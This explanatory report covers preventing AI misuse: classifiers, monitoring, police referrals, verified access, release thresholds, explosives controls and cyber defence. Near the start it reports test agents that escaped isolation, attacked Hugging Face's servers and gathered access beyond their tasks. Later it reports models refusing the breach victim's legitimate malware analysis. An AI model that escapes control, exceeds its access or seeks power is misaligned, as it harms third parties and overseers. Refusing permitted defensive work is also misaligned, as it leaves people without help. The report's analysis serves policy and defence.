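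The differences matter most for prevention. OpenAI was running the models itself, so there was no criminal to arrest, ransom to refuse or customer account to ban. An attacker who wants money will usually stop once an attack costs more than it earns, but these agents kept pursuing something worthless. A defender couldn't have predicted the attack from the value of Hugging Face's data.

The incident was still far from a superintelligence scenario. The agents blocked one another's work, misunderstood the test they were trying to beat, and lost their access to Hugging Face within days. Narayanan and Kapoor's position gains some support because the victim's own defences ended the attack and OpenAI had left out a known precaution. Carlsmith's position also gains some support, because OpenAI found that some agents had stopped working on their own tasks and begun collecting access and information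 that might be useful to the group. This was a small version of the power-seeking he describes, and it arose simply from a test that many agents couldn't pass.

### Measures that serve both, and measures that conflict

A monitor can detect an agent attacking another company's servers whether a criminal ordered the attack or no one did. Isolated test environments, strict limits on what an agent can reach, and prompt software fixes also help in both cases. OpenAI recommends several independent layers of security, so that one flaw isn't enough to let an intruder through. Protecting a model's weights from theft keeps them away from criminals and makes it harder for a misbehaving system to copy itself elsewhere. Careful investigation of an incident can reveal both a weakness in a network and a fault in a model's training.

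Legal liability can also address both kinds of harm. 80,000 Hours suggests holding developers responsible for foreseeable harms from their systems to discourage misuse, and California is now trying something similar after an incident in which no one misused the system. Boone notes that at least eight other states were already suing OpenAI over harm to children and adults who used ChatGPT, including claims that it coached people to hurt or kill others.

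Some measures help with only one of the problems. Checking customers' identities can stop a criminal from getting an account, but it wouldn't have stopped OpenAI's own test. Controls on explosives precursors prevent bombings but have little to do with superintelligence. Training agents to stop and report when a task is impossible, which OpenAI is now expanding, might have prevented the July attack, but it wouldn't stop a thief from using an agent for a task it can complete.

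The two aims conflict most directly in testing. To learn how much a model could help a criminal, a developer has to see what it can do without the usual safeguards. OpenAI ran the July tests with reduced safeguards for this reason, and the agents it was testing escaped and attacked Hugging Face. In later experiments, OpenAI found that running the model with ChatGPT's standard instructions and software could reduce its tendency to break into surrounding systems more than a hundredfold. A developer who left those protections on would have a safer test but might underestimate what a criminal could do after removing them. Better isolation reduces the conflict, but OpenAI had believed its test environment was isolated.

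Faster defence involves a similar trade-off. If attacking agents work in minutes, defenders will want AI systems that can respond without waiting for a person. OpenAI plans to move toward shutting down misbehaving models fully autonomously in severe cases. A defensive agent with broad powers over a network would be valuable against criminals but unusually dangerous if it malfunctioned or someone hijacked it.

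When Hugging Face's staff began analysing the July attack, they asked leading commercial models for help, but safeguards blocked tasks that involved studying malicious software, according to Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026). Fortune (2026) identifies the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which refused much of the work. The staff instead ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on their own machines.

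The open-weight model helped the victim because nobody else could restrict how the staff used it, but a criminal could download the same model and use it just as freely. Anthropic's models responded to the company under attack much as they might have responded to the attacker, because their requests were similar. Under verified access, a developer gives riskier capabilities only to people whose identity and purpose it has checked. This could have let Anthropic tell the two apart, if Hugging Face had signed up before it needed help.

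## What can AI developers do to prevent misuse?

AI developers can train a model to refuse harmful requests, block its harmful answers, ban accounts, check who their customers are, and hold back their riskiest models. These measures make misuse harder to carry out and easier to detect, but none is reliable on its own. Most also work only while the model runs on the developer's own computers.

The main difficulty is dual use: a rule that stops an attacker will sometimes stop a defender too, as Hugging Face's staff found.

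### Refusals and classifiers

During training, a developer rewards the model for declining harmful requests. The model learns a general tendency to decline them rather than a list of forbidden words, so it can refuse a request that nobody anticipated, but it can also misjudge one. A "jailbreak" is an input that gets a model to comply with a harmful request despite this training.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in the company's own cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Outsiders may find jailbreaks that work better, and persistent attackers can try repeatedly. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, eight attempts would have about an even chance of producing at least one harmful answer.

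A classifier adds protection because a request that gets past the model may not get past a separate program. Some classifiers read the request or the answer, while others inspect the model's internal activity. Guru and colleagues describe real-time safeguards that block clearly prohibited work, such as developing ransomware, on Anthropic's most capable models.

Security testing is harder for classifiers to judge, because a request contains no proof that the target's owner agreed to the test. Layers of safeguards can also fail together, as they did in GAO's covert test.

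A developer can make its safeguards stricter, but stricter safeguards also hinder honest users more. OpenAI warned before releasing Astra that its checks might interrupt legitimate work, including long tasks with no obvious connection to cybersecurity. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), the company acknowledged that its limits would also prevent some agencies and businesses from fixing their own security weaknesses.

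Better judgement can reduce both kinds of error. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra handled unsafe requests more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol and also refused fewer harmless ones, though this is again the company's own finding.

### Monitoring and bans

Some misuse is visible only when someone studies an account over days or weeks. A developer's investigators can compare the account's conversations, connect it with other accounts and recognise the habits of a known group. They can then ban the user and warn victims. What they learn can also improve other safeguards. After studying 832 banned accounts, Anthropic updated its classifiers to look for the behaviour that distinguished the most dangerous users.

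Monitoring often detects misuse too late to prevent harm, as with the hacktivist whose campaign lasted a month. Even after a developer bans an account, the person behind it may open another or steal one.

OpenAI has added a response between doing nothing and banning a user. If OpenAI assesses an account as higher risk, the model refuses a wider range of requests, and the monitoring systems take more of the user's activity into account. A user wrongly assessed as higher risk loses some answers but keeps the account.

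### Why most alarms are false

Very few users are planning an attack, so even an accurate detector mostly flags innocent people. If a chatbot had 100 million users and 100 of them were planning an attack, a detector that was right about 99% of the planners and 99% of everyone else would flag 99 planners and almost a million innocent people. Only about one flag in 10,000 would be correct.

Human review helps a great deal. The table assumes that each reviewer is also 99% accurate and errs independently of the detector and the other reviewer.

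| After this check | Planners still flagged | Innocent people still flagged | Correct alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector | 99 | 999,999 | About 1 in 10,000 |
| One human review | 98 | 10,000 | About 1 in 100 |
| A second human review | 97 | 100 | About half |

At five minutes per alarm, the first review would take more than 80,000 hours, or roughly 46 people working full time for a year. A large company could afford that. Assuming that the detector and the two reviewers make unrelated mistakes is a bigger problem, because a violent scene from a novel might fool all three. Reviewers may also be much less than 99% accurate when they have only a few pages of text from a stranger.

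The company could instead use a more cautious detector. If it flagged only one honest user in 100,000 and caught half of the planners, it would raise 1,000 false alarms and 50 correct ones. About one alarm in 21 would be correct, but the detector would miss the other 50 planners. Which detector is better depends on what happens to the people it flags. Withholding one answer from an innocent person does little harm, so a company can do that on weak evidence. Closing an account requires better evidence, and calling the police requires much better evidence than that.

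False alarms also affect some users more than others. Suppose that two million of the 100 million users are chemists or security testers, and that half of the first detector's false alarms concern them. It would flag one in four of these people, even though its false-alarm rate for all users is only 1%. Rescorla points out that models sometimes refuse innocuous requests, which gives honest users a reason to try again. A chemist who is repeatedly refused may rephrase the question, as an attacker would, so persistence alone is weak evidence of bad intentions.

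Misuse is even harder to detect when each request looks innocent on its own. Suppose an AI system has 100 million honest users and 100 people planning an attack, and each of three kinds of request comes from one honest user in 50 and half of the planners. Any one of these requests is almost useless as a warning. If the requests were unrelated, about 800 honest users and 12 or 13 planners would make all three, so an alarm triggered by all three would be correct about one time in 65. But requests are often related, and a chemistry teacher might have good reasons to make all three, so the real number of honest users flagged would be higher.

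This method would also miss most of the planners, and it works only if the company keeps people's conversations and links them. OpenAI says Astra is better than its predecessor at recognising serious risks that emerge from context rather than an explicit request. That should help within a conversation, but a model can't consider facts it isn't given.

### When should a company tell the police?

In February 2026 an 18-year-old killed eight people in a shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI had banned the shooter's ChatGPT account in June 2025. In a letter to a Canadian minister, OpenAI said that an automated system had detected the account and that human reviewers had then considered whether to refer it to the police. They found no "credible and imminent planning", the company's standard for a referral, so they didn't report it.

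CIPPIC, a technology law clinic at the University of Ottawa, describes an internal debate at OpenAI in which some employees urged the company to alert Canadian police. After the ban, the shooter opened a second account and kept talking to ChatGPT before the attack, according to Security Management. The family of a badly wounded child has sued OpenAI, alleging that it knew of long-range planning for a mass-casualty attack and did nothing.

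OpenAI's detector and reviewers had already picked out the account, so the flood of false alarms doesn't explain this failure. The dispute was over the standard for referring users to police, because a requirement of "imminent" planning excludes a person who is dangerous but hasn't chosen a date. Engadget's *OpenAI will notify authorities of credible threats* reports that the company has since promised to tell police about threats even if the user names no target or time. BetaKit's *OpenAI says it would have reported Tumbler Ridge shooter to police* reports that OpenAI would refer the same messages under the new rules.

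Global News reports that OpenAI wrote in a letter soon after the shooting that it had first changed its criteria for telling the police "several months ago". So before the attack, OpenAI may have already adopted a standard that would have caught the account, but not applied it to people it had already banned. When a company lowers its threshold for telling the police, it should review its recent bans against the new threshold. This would take fairly little work, since reviewers have already narrowed down the accounts to check.

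Hindsight makes the decision look easier than it was. To judge it fairly, we would need to know how many other accounts alarmed reviewers as much in 2025 but belonged to people who never hurt anyone. If there were five, OpenAI should clearly have reported them all, but if there were 5,000, the police might have struggled to find the dangerous one.

In a more recent case, a conversation did reach the police. Singh (2026), in *Man arrested after allegedly discussing Sydney childcare mass shooting plans*, reports that Australian police arrested a 29-year-old man on 18 October after Interpol, which passes information between national police forces, flagged his chats with Claude. He had allegedly told Claude that he would shoot children at a childcare centre near his home. Singh does not say who alerted Interpol. It may have been Anthropic, which says it may share user data with police in certain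 emergencies.

Prosecutors said releasing him could have a "catastrophic" outcome, and the court kept him in custody for a mental health assessment. His lawyer called the messages an outburst caused by stress after he had tried to use Claude to treat an ear infection. He is charged with using a phone or internet service to menace, harass or offend, so the charge concerns the messages rather than preparations for an attack. It is unclear from the evidence reported in October whether the arrest prevented a massacre or jailed a man who would never have acted.

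The privacy objection is that a company can't find the few people it should report without monitoring everyone else. People tell chatbots about their illnesses, marriages and worst thoughts, often because they don't want to tell another person. If they expect the company to call the police, some will stop talking, including people a chatbot might have persuaded to get help. Others will switch to a model that nobody monitors. A mistaken report can also bring armed officers to the home of someone in a mental health crisis.

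After the Tumbler Ridge tragedy, Canada's justice minister said the government would step in if OpenAI didn't change its approach. Michael Geist, a Canadian law professor, argues in *More Transparency Not Police Reporting* (2026) against responding with more reports to the police. He favours more openness about how the companies act. CIPPIC complains that companies decide for themselves whether to report and face no public accountability when they get it wrong.

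A company can report people to the police and still be open about how it does so. It could publish its standard for reporting, the number of people it reports each year and the share of reports that police considered credible. These figures would help show whether it reports too many people or too few.

The case for reporting a user is strongest when a trained person has read the conversation and believes the user intends serious violence, even if the user hasn't set a date. An automated alarm isn't enough, because such alarms are often wrong. BetaKit's *OpenAI connection to Tumbler Ridge tragedy* describes a similar process at OpenAI, where a small team reads flagged conversations. But these reviewers are trained on the company's usage policies, and judging whether a stranger will turn violent is a different skill. OpenAI says it has since consulted mental health, behavioural and police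 experts on its criteria.

### Verified access

Verified access removes some of this guesswork. Anthropic offers it to security professionals through a scheme it expanded to three tiers in October 2026, according to its *Cyber Verification Program*. In the table, a red team is a group that attacks an organisation's systems with permission in order to find their weaknesses.

| Tier | Work it covers | Who can apply | Maximum users |
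|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to attacks, studying malware, checking reported flaws | Organisations and individuals | No default limit |
| Red Team Access | Authorised test attacks and development of attack tools | Organisations | 75 |
| Specialized Access | Authorised test attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations, after a review in collaboration with the US government | 25 |

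Developers can use verification to establish facts that a classifier can't detect, such as whether a security test is authorized. An in-house red team, for example, has to confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. Some uses, including extortion, election interference and physical damage, remain forbidden in every access tier.

The Defense Access tier covers the kind of work Hugging Face's staff were trying to do in July. Anthropic aims to decide on applications within two days. That is slow for a company under attack, so organisations that might need access should apply before an emergency. Even approved users may have some requests blocked by mistake.

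OpenAI runs a similar programme called Daybreak. Individuals can apply for Daybreak Blue, which relaxes some models' refusals for defensive work. Daybreak Red is for approved organisations that carry out test attacks, and it includes models specialised for cybersecurity. Both levels forbid work on systems the user isn't authorised to test. Individuals must sign in with a physical security key, a small device that makes it harder for anyone else to use their accounts.

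To limit the damage from stolen keys, Anthropic requires participants in its Defense Access programme to replace their API keys at least every seven days. A suspected ShinyHunters affiliate used one stolen key for three weeks, which this rule would have cut to one week at most. From 15 December 2026, the programme will no longer allow long-lived keys.

Identity checks also can't predict what someone will do. An employee with a clean record might sell access or use it against a former employer. Anthropic requires everyone in the programme, except some organisations, to let it retain data for monitoring, so verified users usually give up some privacy in exchange for more freedom.

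The checks favour established companies. A small testing firm without a recognised accreditation needs, among other things, a year-old business registration and at least two testers with professional certificates. A talented self-taught tester can get Defense Access but not the higher tiers. Both programmes are for cybersecurity, so they don't help a chemistry teacher or a quarry's explosives engineer whose questions trigger a false alarm.

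### How companies set thresholds

Companies also have written rules for deciding when a model needs stronger protection. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two levels of dangerous capability, High and Critical, in each field it tracks. Simplified definitions for cybersecurity are given below.

| Level | What the model can do | What OpenAI requires |
|---|---|---|
| High | Remove bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-protected targets | Strong safeguards before release, and security controls during development |
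| Critical | Find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack from a general goal | Safeguards during development too, and a halt to further development until OpenAI has specified a suitable standard |

OpenAI's capability levels measure what a model can do before safeguards restrict it. The company tests versions that rarely refuse requests, using the best available scaffolding, and treats the results as a minimum estimate of the model's abilities. It then judges separately whether the safeguards reduce the risk enough for release. Even a model rated Critical can be released if OpenAI is satisfied with its safeguards.

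OpenAI first treated a model as High in cybersecurity in February 2026. On 7 August it announced that it couldn't rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level, and on 1 September it concluded that Astra had. Outside tests leave some room for disagreement, since Astra did worse in Irregular's tests than in AISI's.

OpenAI wrote the thresholds, judged the evidence and decided that its safeguards were sufficient. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in part of its training and a longer hold on its largest planned run, while smaller-scale work continued under stricter controls. On 1 September, the company rated Astra Critical and declared its safeguards adequate in the same announcement. It released the model two days later. OpenAI could say that its rule on halting development never applied, because the safeguards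 were ready by the time it confirmed the rating. A critic could reply that a company under commercial pressure shouldn't make these decisions itself.

The pauses delayed OpenAI's work, so the framework had a practical effect. But a company can change its own rules. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI is rewriting the framework as its models approach the highest levels. A revision might fix real gaps or weaken inconvenient requirements, and outsiders would have to compare the two versions to tell which.

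The 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lets the company relax its requirements if another developer releases an equally dangerous model without comparable safeguards. To do so, OpenAI must confirm the release, announce the change, judge that it wouldn't meaningfully raise the overall risk, and remain more protective than the other developer. The reasoning is that one company's caution achieves little if attackers can use another company's model. But the least careful developer could then end up influencing everyone's standards.

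### Where ordinary explosives fit

OpenAI's framework has no threshold for ordinary explosives and doesn't include them in its research category either. It tracks biological and chemical weapons together, with High and Critical levels like those for cybersecurity. Nuclear and radiological weapons are in the research category, which has no such levels, partly because nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development without access to classified information.

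OpenAI's framework tracks risks of "severe harm", which means thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The harm must also be something that attackers couldn't have caused in the same way with the tools of about 2021. Homemade bombs normally fail both tests, since they kill far fewer people and bombers have built them without AI for centuries.

OpenAI's framework has no threshold for ordinary explosives, so a model's skill with them wouldn't by itself delay its release. OpenAI says its other safeguards also cover less severe harms, and a request for help with a bomb can still trigger a refusal or a ban.

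Anthropic has classifiers for high-yield explosives, but when it paid outsiders to look for weaknesses in its strictest safeguards, the testing was about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, according to Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*.

Developers have good reason to put the most effort into weapons that could kill thousands, but thresholds based on the size of a single event can overlook harm that builds up slowly. A chatbot that helped many bombers a little might never cause an event large enough to meet the threshold. For bombs, a better rule would set a maximum rate of harmful answers and require the company to publish its results. Companies could probably raise the refusal rate that Tech Against Terrorism found for explosives without much inconvenience to honest chemists, as long as they distinguish attack plans from ordinary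 questions.

### Delayed and restricted release

If a company doubts its safeguards, it can delay a model or give it to only a few people. OpenAI postponed parts of Astra's development and release. It initially limited the model's most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers and planned to extend those abilities to Daybreak Blue. In late 2026, OpenAI still relaxed Astra's refusals only for Daybreak Red customers, so most defenders had the model with its standard restrictions.

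Guru and colleagues describe Anthropic's Project Glasswing as a way to study the offensive abilities of the company's most capable model and design safeguards before wider release. The project has also found large numbers of software flaws for maintainers to fix.

Developers can restrict a model's release to give defenders a head start. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls the present a "defender's window", a brief period in which AI can give defenders an advantage before dangerous abilities become widely available. But the extra time helps only if maintainers use it to fix flaws, and the backlog in Anthropic's ledger suggests that much of the window could pass before they catch up.

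A restricted release also gives a few companies privileged access. A large software maker may be able to search its products for security flaws with a model that a small competitor or a public hospital can't use. If the developer chooses the recipients poorly, the organisations with the weakest defences will get help last. The restriction also loses much of its value once another developer releases a similar model. That may not take long, since Rescorla cites measurements in which the newest Chinese open-weight models compete with leading closed models on some tasks.

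### Open-weight models

The developer of an open-weight model has to make its most important safety decisions before release. It can test how people might misuse the model, train the model to refuse, leave dangerous material out of the training data, or withhold the weights. Under OpenAI's framework, releasing a model's weights can require a new assessment. The framework also recommends testing the model after further training, since attackers could retrain it.

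After a developer releases a model's weights, it can no longer monitor or recall the copies. It can publish a safer version, but it can't make anyone switch to it. Training the model to refuse harmful requests may still stop a casual user, but it won't stop someone who uses a version altered to comply.

A company that hosts an open-weight model for customers can still add classifiers and ban accounts. Many people will use such a service because the most capable models need expensive hardware. These measures give society some control over ordinary users, but little over a state or a well-funded criminal group that runs the model on its own machines.

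Rescorla considers it impractical to prevent misuse by sophisticated users. He calls safeguards on hosted models "modestly effective" and notes that open models are already powerful enough for many harmful purposes, so he recommends concentrating on the consequences of misuse. His argument supports having banks stop fraudulent payments and shops watch sales of explosives precursors. It gives developers less reason to abandon safeguards, because many would-be attackers are not sophisticated, and the study of banned accounts shows that even some capable ones use closely monitored products.

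There is also a serious case for releasing weights. Open-weight models help researchers, people with little money, and defenders such as Hugging Face. They also let people keep their messages on their own machines, where no foreign company can read them.

People who use a hosted model have to trust the company that runs it, while people who download one have to trust whoever trained it. A model from an untrustworthy developer might behave maliciously in ways its users don't notice. Rescorla argues that trusted developers should therefore offer both hosted and downloadable models. If cautious companies stopped publishing weights, people who needed an open model would have to get it from somebody else.

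Withholding a model that is no better at hacking than those already available for download would protect almost nobody. But releasing the first open-weight model to reach a new level of hacking ability makes that ability permanently available to every attacker. Its developer has good reason to wait until defenders have used comparable models to find and fix the most serious flaws.

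## What can governments, shops and network defenders do?

Shops, network defenders and police can stop an attack without knowing whether the attacker used AI. A shop assistant who refuses to sell a restricted chemical stops a bomber whether the instructions came from a chatbot or an old manual. These defences matter because the safeguards on AI models can be bypassed. According to Lichtenberg, GAO's report on its covert test cites a June 2026 statement in which Anthropic said every safeguard in the industry is vulnerable to jailbreaks.

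Rescorla doubts that anyone can keep capable models from sophisticated attackers, and he concludes that most of the defence against chemical, biological and nuclear weapons has to happen in the physical world, through limiting sales of materials, watching for people trying to get them, and ordinary police and intelligence work. He doesn't discuss homemade bombs, but his argument also applies to them because their makers need materials too. In *Defense Against the AI Dark Arts* (2024), Zelikow, Cuéllar and colleagues also wanted governments to look beyond the safety of companies' products and prepare for what "the worst people in the world" might do with the most advanced models.

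The main objection is that these defences adapt slowly. The EU's first law on explosives precursors entered into force in 2013, and its replacement didn't apply until 2021. AI models went from beating AISI's weakly defended test network to beating its hardened one between April and December 2026. The objection is more serious for cyberattacks than for bombs, because a better model can find new ways into a network but can't remove a bomber's need to buy materials.

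### How controls on explosives precursors work

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2019/1148* (2019) restricts the more dangerous explosives precursors, generally products above a set concentration, and requires sellers to watch for suspicious purchases of the rest.

| | Restricted products | Other regulated products |
|---|---|---|
| Who can buy them | Professionals who need them, and members of the public with a licence if their country offers one | Anyone |
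| What the seller checks | Identity, plus a licence or the buyer's business and intended use | Nothing routinely |
| What happens if a purchase looks suspicious | The seller reports it within 24 hours | The seller reports it within 24 hours |

To get a licence, a member of the public has to show a legitimate need. The authorities also consider whether a weaker or different product would do, whether the applicant has a criminal record, and how the applicant would store the product. A licence lasts at most three years, and the seller writes the amount sold on it. The EU allows no licences for some chemicals because the public has no legitimate use for them in concentrated form.

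Countries can also refuse to license anyone. The European Commission's *Legislation on chemicals used in Home Made Explosives* (2025) lists bans on public access in 16 EU countries, including France, Italy and Poland, and licensing in eight, including Sweden and the Netherlands.

A farmer who wants a restricted product for work doesn't need a licence. The seller asks for identification, business details and the intended use, then judges whether that use makes sense for a farm. The seller keeps this information for 18 months, because a bomber may wait a long time before using the product.

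Sellers have to report a suspicious purchase even if they refuse the sale. A bomber whom one shop turns away can try another, but a report gives the police a chance to find them. Warning signs include a customer who can't plausibly explain what the product is for or won't show identification. Each country runs a contact point that takes reports day and night.

Online marketplaces also have to look for suspicious purchases and report them, but the sellers check identities and licences. A marketplace isn't liable under the regulation for missing a suspicious purchase if its procedures were reasonable.

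A shop can spot attackers more easily than an AI company can. Few people try to buy restricted products, and most of them have an obvious reason. The seller can also ask a question and judge the answer.

### Do the controls prevent attacks?

Controls on explosives precursors probably prevent some bombings, but there are no public figures on how many. According to the European Parliament's *Marketing and use of explosives precursors* (2017), the Commission's review of the EU's 2013 law found that it had helped to reduce the amount of precursors on the market. Countries had also received more reports of suspicious purchases, thefts and disappearances, and suppliers had reported no significant economic losses.

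These results show that the law changed, at little cost, what people could buy. They are weaker evidence about whether it reduced bombings. Sales may have fallen mainly because gardeners and hobbyists switched products, and reports may have risen because shops became more alert or because suspicious attempts to buy became more common.

The 2013 law also had clear failures. The European Commission lists attacks with homemade explosives that took place after the law entered into force, in Paris in 2015, Brussels in 2016, Manchester and London's Parsons Green in 2017, and Lyon in 2019. When the Commission proposed the present regulation, it acknowledged that people were still using precursors to make explosives illegally. The review had found that shops struggled to recognise which products the rules covered and that authorities struggled to police internet sales. The present regulation therefore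 requires sellers to make sure their staff know which products it covers, and gives online marketplaces duties of their own.

A list of successful attacks can't show how many plots the controls stopped. In February 2011, a chemical supplier helped stop one by telling the FBI about a suspicious order from Khalid Aldawsari, a student in Texas. The FBI found that he had researched possible targets and had already bought other materials elsewhere. A court later sentenced him to life in prison.

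The Texas case shows why sellers' vigilance can be useful even when it is imperfect. If a bomber needs to buy from three sellers and each has a 20% chance of reporting the purchase, the chance that at least one does is about half. A careful bomber could lower that chance by choosing inattentive sellers, so a few such shops can weaken the whole system.

Some people might respond to the controls by choosing another weapon. In its February 2026 counter-terrorism agenda, the European Commission notes that terrorists have turned to cheap methods such as knives and vehicles. A study that counted only bombings could overstate how much violence the controls prevent. Researchers could compare countries with bans to those with licences, counting attacks of every kind as well as seizures of homemade explosives.

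AI could create a new problem if it helped bombers find substitutes that the rules don't cover. The regulation lets the Commission add chemicals to the reporting list urgently, and lets countries act first if they have good reason. The Commission consulted the public on the regulation in spring 2025 and was still reviewing it in February 2026, partly because manuals for homemade explosives keep circulating online.

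### Weaker controls in the United States

The United States requires a licence or permit to buy finished explosives but has no general federal system like the EU's for controlling sales of precursors to the public. In 2007 Congress told the Department of Homeland Security to regulate sales of one common fertiliser chemical. The department proposed rules in 2011 but hadn't finalised them more than a decade later.

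Another programme, also from 2007, required high-risk chemical facilities to protect themselves against terrorists. The department discontinued it after Congress's authorisation lapsed in July 2023, according to GAO's *Chemical Security*. The facilities had used it to check staff against the government's terrorist watchlist, which private companies can't do by themselves. In May 2026 the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which had run the programme, was still exploring whether its other powers would let it offer such checks. GAO recommended in September that the department find a way to offer them.

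CISA has also lost most of the people who did this work. Its chemical-sector staff fell from 214 in the 2024 financial year to 52 in 2025, which is a quarter of its authorised positions.

Restoring the programme would make it harder for a terrorist to work inside a chemical plant or steal from one. It would do much less to prevent small purchases, or to stop a private individual from passing materials to a bomber, as someone allegedly did in the Palm Springs case.

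CISA's Office for Bombing Prevention is not a regulator, so it can't require shops to check their customers. Chemical Facility Security News' *CISA Withdraws OBP ICR Reinstatement Request* (2026) reports that official approval for some of the office's information forms expired in August 2023, and that in October 2026 CISA withdrew its renewal request without giving a reason.

American sellers can still report suspicious orders voluntarily, as the Texas supplier did. Congress could require all sellers to report them without creating a full licensing system. Shops would have to train staff, and some innocent customers would attract police attention, but the EU's experience suggests the economic cost would be small.

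### The American law on teaching bomb-making

Since 1999, section 842(p) of Title 18 of the US Code has made it a crime to teach someone to make or use a bomb, or to distribute written instructions, with the intent that the information be used for a federal crime of violence. It is also a crime to do so knowing that a particular recipient plans to use the information that way. The maximum sentence is 20 years.

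The law works well against human instructors. If a man gets bomb-making instructions from a chatbot and sends them to a friend who has told him about a planned bombing, prosecutors can charge the man even though he didn't write the instructions.

The law is hard to apply to chatbots. It covers people and companies, not software, so prosecutors would have to prove what the AI company intended or knew. No major AI company intends for its customers to bomb anyone. A prosecutor might argue that the company knows about a bomb plot once a customer describes it to the chatbot, but usually no employee has read the conversation before the chatbot answers. A company that publishes an open-weight model doesn't even know who will use it or why.

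The case against a company would be stronger if an employee had read the conversation, understood the plan and left the account open. A law meant to discourage help for bombers could therefore give companies a reason to read fewer conversations, even though reading them might expose a bomber.

Legal liability for publishing dangerous instructions can depend heavily on intent. In 1997, a US appeals court allowed relatives of three murder victims to sue Paladin Press, which had published a manual for contract killers that the murderer followed. Paladin had conceded, for the purposes of the case, that it intended to help criminals, a concession that an AI company would never make if it trains its chatbot to refuse such requests.

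Congress could drop the requirement of intent or knowledge, but the law would then threaten chemistry teachers, journalists and novelists, and courts might strike it down for violating free speech. A narrower law could require AI companies to take reasonable care when a user has expressed a wish to hurt people. A court could then examine how well the company had tested its safeguards and how it had responded to earlier failures, without having to decide what a chatbot "knows".

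### How network defenders can limit the damage

Many of the AI-assisted attacks that Anthropic has described relied on familiar weaknesses, such as stolen passwords, so familiar defences can stop them or limit the damage.

Organisations can install security fixes faster, starting with the flaws that attackers are most likely to use. If attackers exploit 1.4% of flaws, an organisation with 1,000 unpatched flaws would expect about 14 of them to be ones that attackers use. It can't know in advance exactly which 14, but it can start with flaws that the US government lists as already exploited and with computers that anyone on the internet can reach. Installing each fix on a few machines first reduces the risk that a faulty fix will stop the whole organisation from working.

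Stronger login methods make stolen passwords less useful. Many services also ask for a code from the user's phone, but a criminal with a convincing fake login page can ask for the code too and use it within seconds. Passkeys, which are digital credentials stored on the user's device, and physical security keys prevent this because they work only with the genuine website. Either would probably have protected hotel guests from the fake login pages in the Russian-linked campaign, though not from malware they installed themselves.

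Backups let an organisation recover without paying criminals to unlock its files. At least one copy has to be somewhere an intruder can't alter or delete it, and staff have to practise restoring from it. Staff who have never practised may discover during an attack that a vital database is missing from the backup or that recovery takes three weeks.

But backups don't help when a criminal threatens to publish stolen data, as in the extortion case of August 2025. The best protection then is to store less data. The owner of the bicycle shop could let a payment company handle card details, so that a thief who broke into the shop's website would find no stored card numbers.

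AI can help with all of this, and Rescorla thinks it could also help rewrite old software in safer programming languages. Much important software uses older languages such as C, in which a small mistake can let an attacker read or change parts of a computer's memory. Newer languages such as Rust prevent many of these mistakes, but rewriting old programs by hand has usually cost too much. In 2026 engineers used Anthropic's Fable model to move Bun, a tool that runs web software, to Rust in less than two weeks.

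Bun's older version was not in C, and there are fewer examples of AI rewriting C programs this way. People also can't carefully review so much new code, so a rewrite might remove one kind of flaw and introduce others. Rescorla considers the security benefits an open question and expects attackers to stay ahead in the short term.

Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, found 271 flaws in it with Anthropic's Mythos model. One of its engineers argues that software contains a finite number of flaws, which AI could eventually help to remove. Rescorla replies that Mozilla's experience isn't typical, because it had early access to the model. Most software makers have to search for flaws while attackers are searching too.

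### Why small organisations lag

In a small shop or clinic, the person responsible for the computers may also order supplies and answer the phone. Cheap AI tools could do some of the security work, but somebody still has to choose them, give them access and deal with what they find.

Rescorla points out that many critical systems, including some in hospitals and water supply, lack funds and staff, and that widely used free software often has a very small budget. He wants governments to identify the most important systems, fund work on them and coordinate the repairs. This would help small organisations that never apply for a grant, because a fix to a shared program protects everyone who installs it.

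Under its NIS2 directive, the EU also requires many organisations in important sectors to manage software flaws, keep backups and use stronger logins where appropriate. Countries had until October 2024 to put the directive into national law, but in February 2026 the European Commission was still urging them to do so. NIS2 exempts most small companies, which spares them the paperwork but leaves out many of the organisations with the weakest defences.

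Rules for software makers can indirectly protect small organisations. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act will require makers of software and connected devices to provide security updates, though most of its duties don't apply until December 2027. If those updates install automatically, they can fix a flaw without a shop owner having to know about it.

The United States has concentrated on reporting. A 2022 law told CISA to require organisations in critical sectors such as energy and health care to report serious cyber incidents and ransom payments. Congress set a deadline of October 2025 for the final rule, but it reached White House review only in October 2026, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *CISA Sends CIRCIA Reporting Final Rule to OMB* (2026). Many commenters on the draft wanted CISA to narrow the rule and reduce the burden. The reports would help show whether attacks are becoming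 more damaging, but they come after a break-in, so they don't prevent it.

### What AI laws require

The laws that deal most directly with misuse of advanced models are the EU's AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. All three focus on the largest developers and the most serious harms. They treat help with ordinary explosives very differently from help with chemical or biological weapons.

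The AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model poses such risk if training it took more than 10 trillion trillion calculations. The developer has to test the model, assess and reduce its systemic risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, explains how to comply. Every signatory has to examine four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; large-scale cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation.

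SB 53 requires large developers to publish a plan for managing "catastrophic risks" and follow it. The RAISE Act, as New York lawmakers amended it in 2026, closely resembles SB 53 but has a shorter deadline for reporting incidents.

| | EU AI Act and Code of Practice | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | In force for these models | In force since January 2026 | Due to take effect in January 2027 |
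| Time to report a serious incident | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
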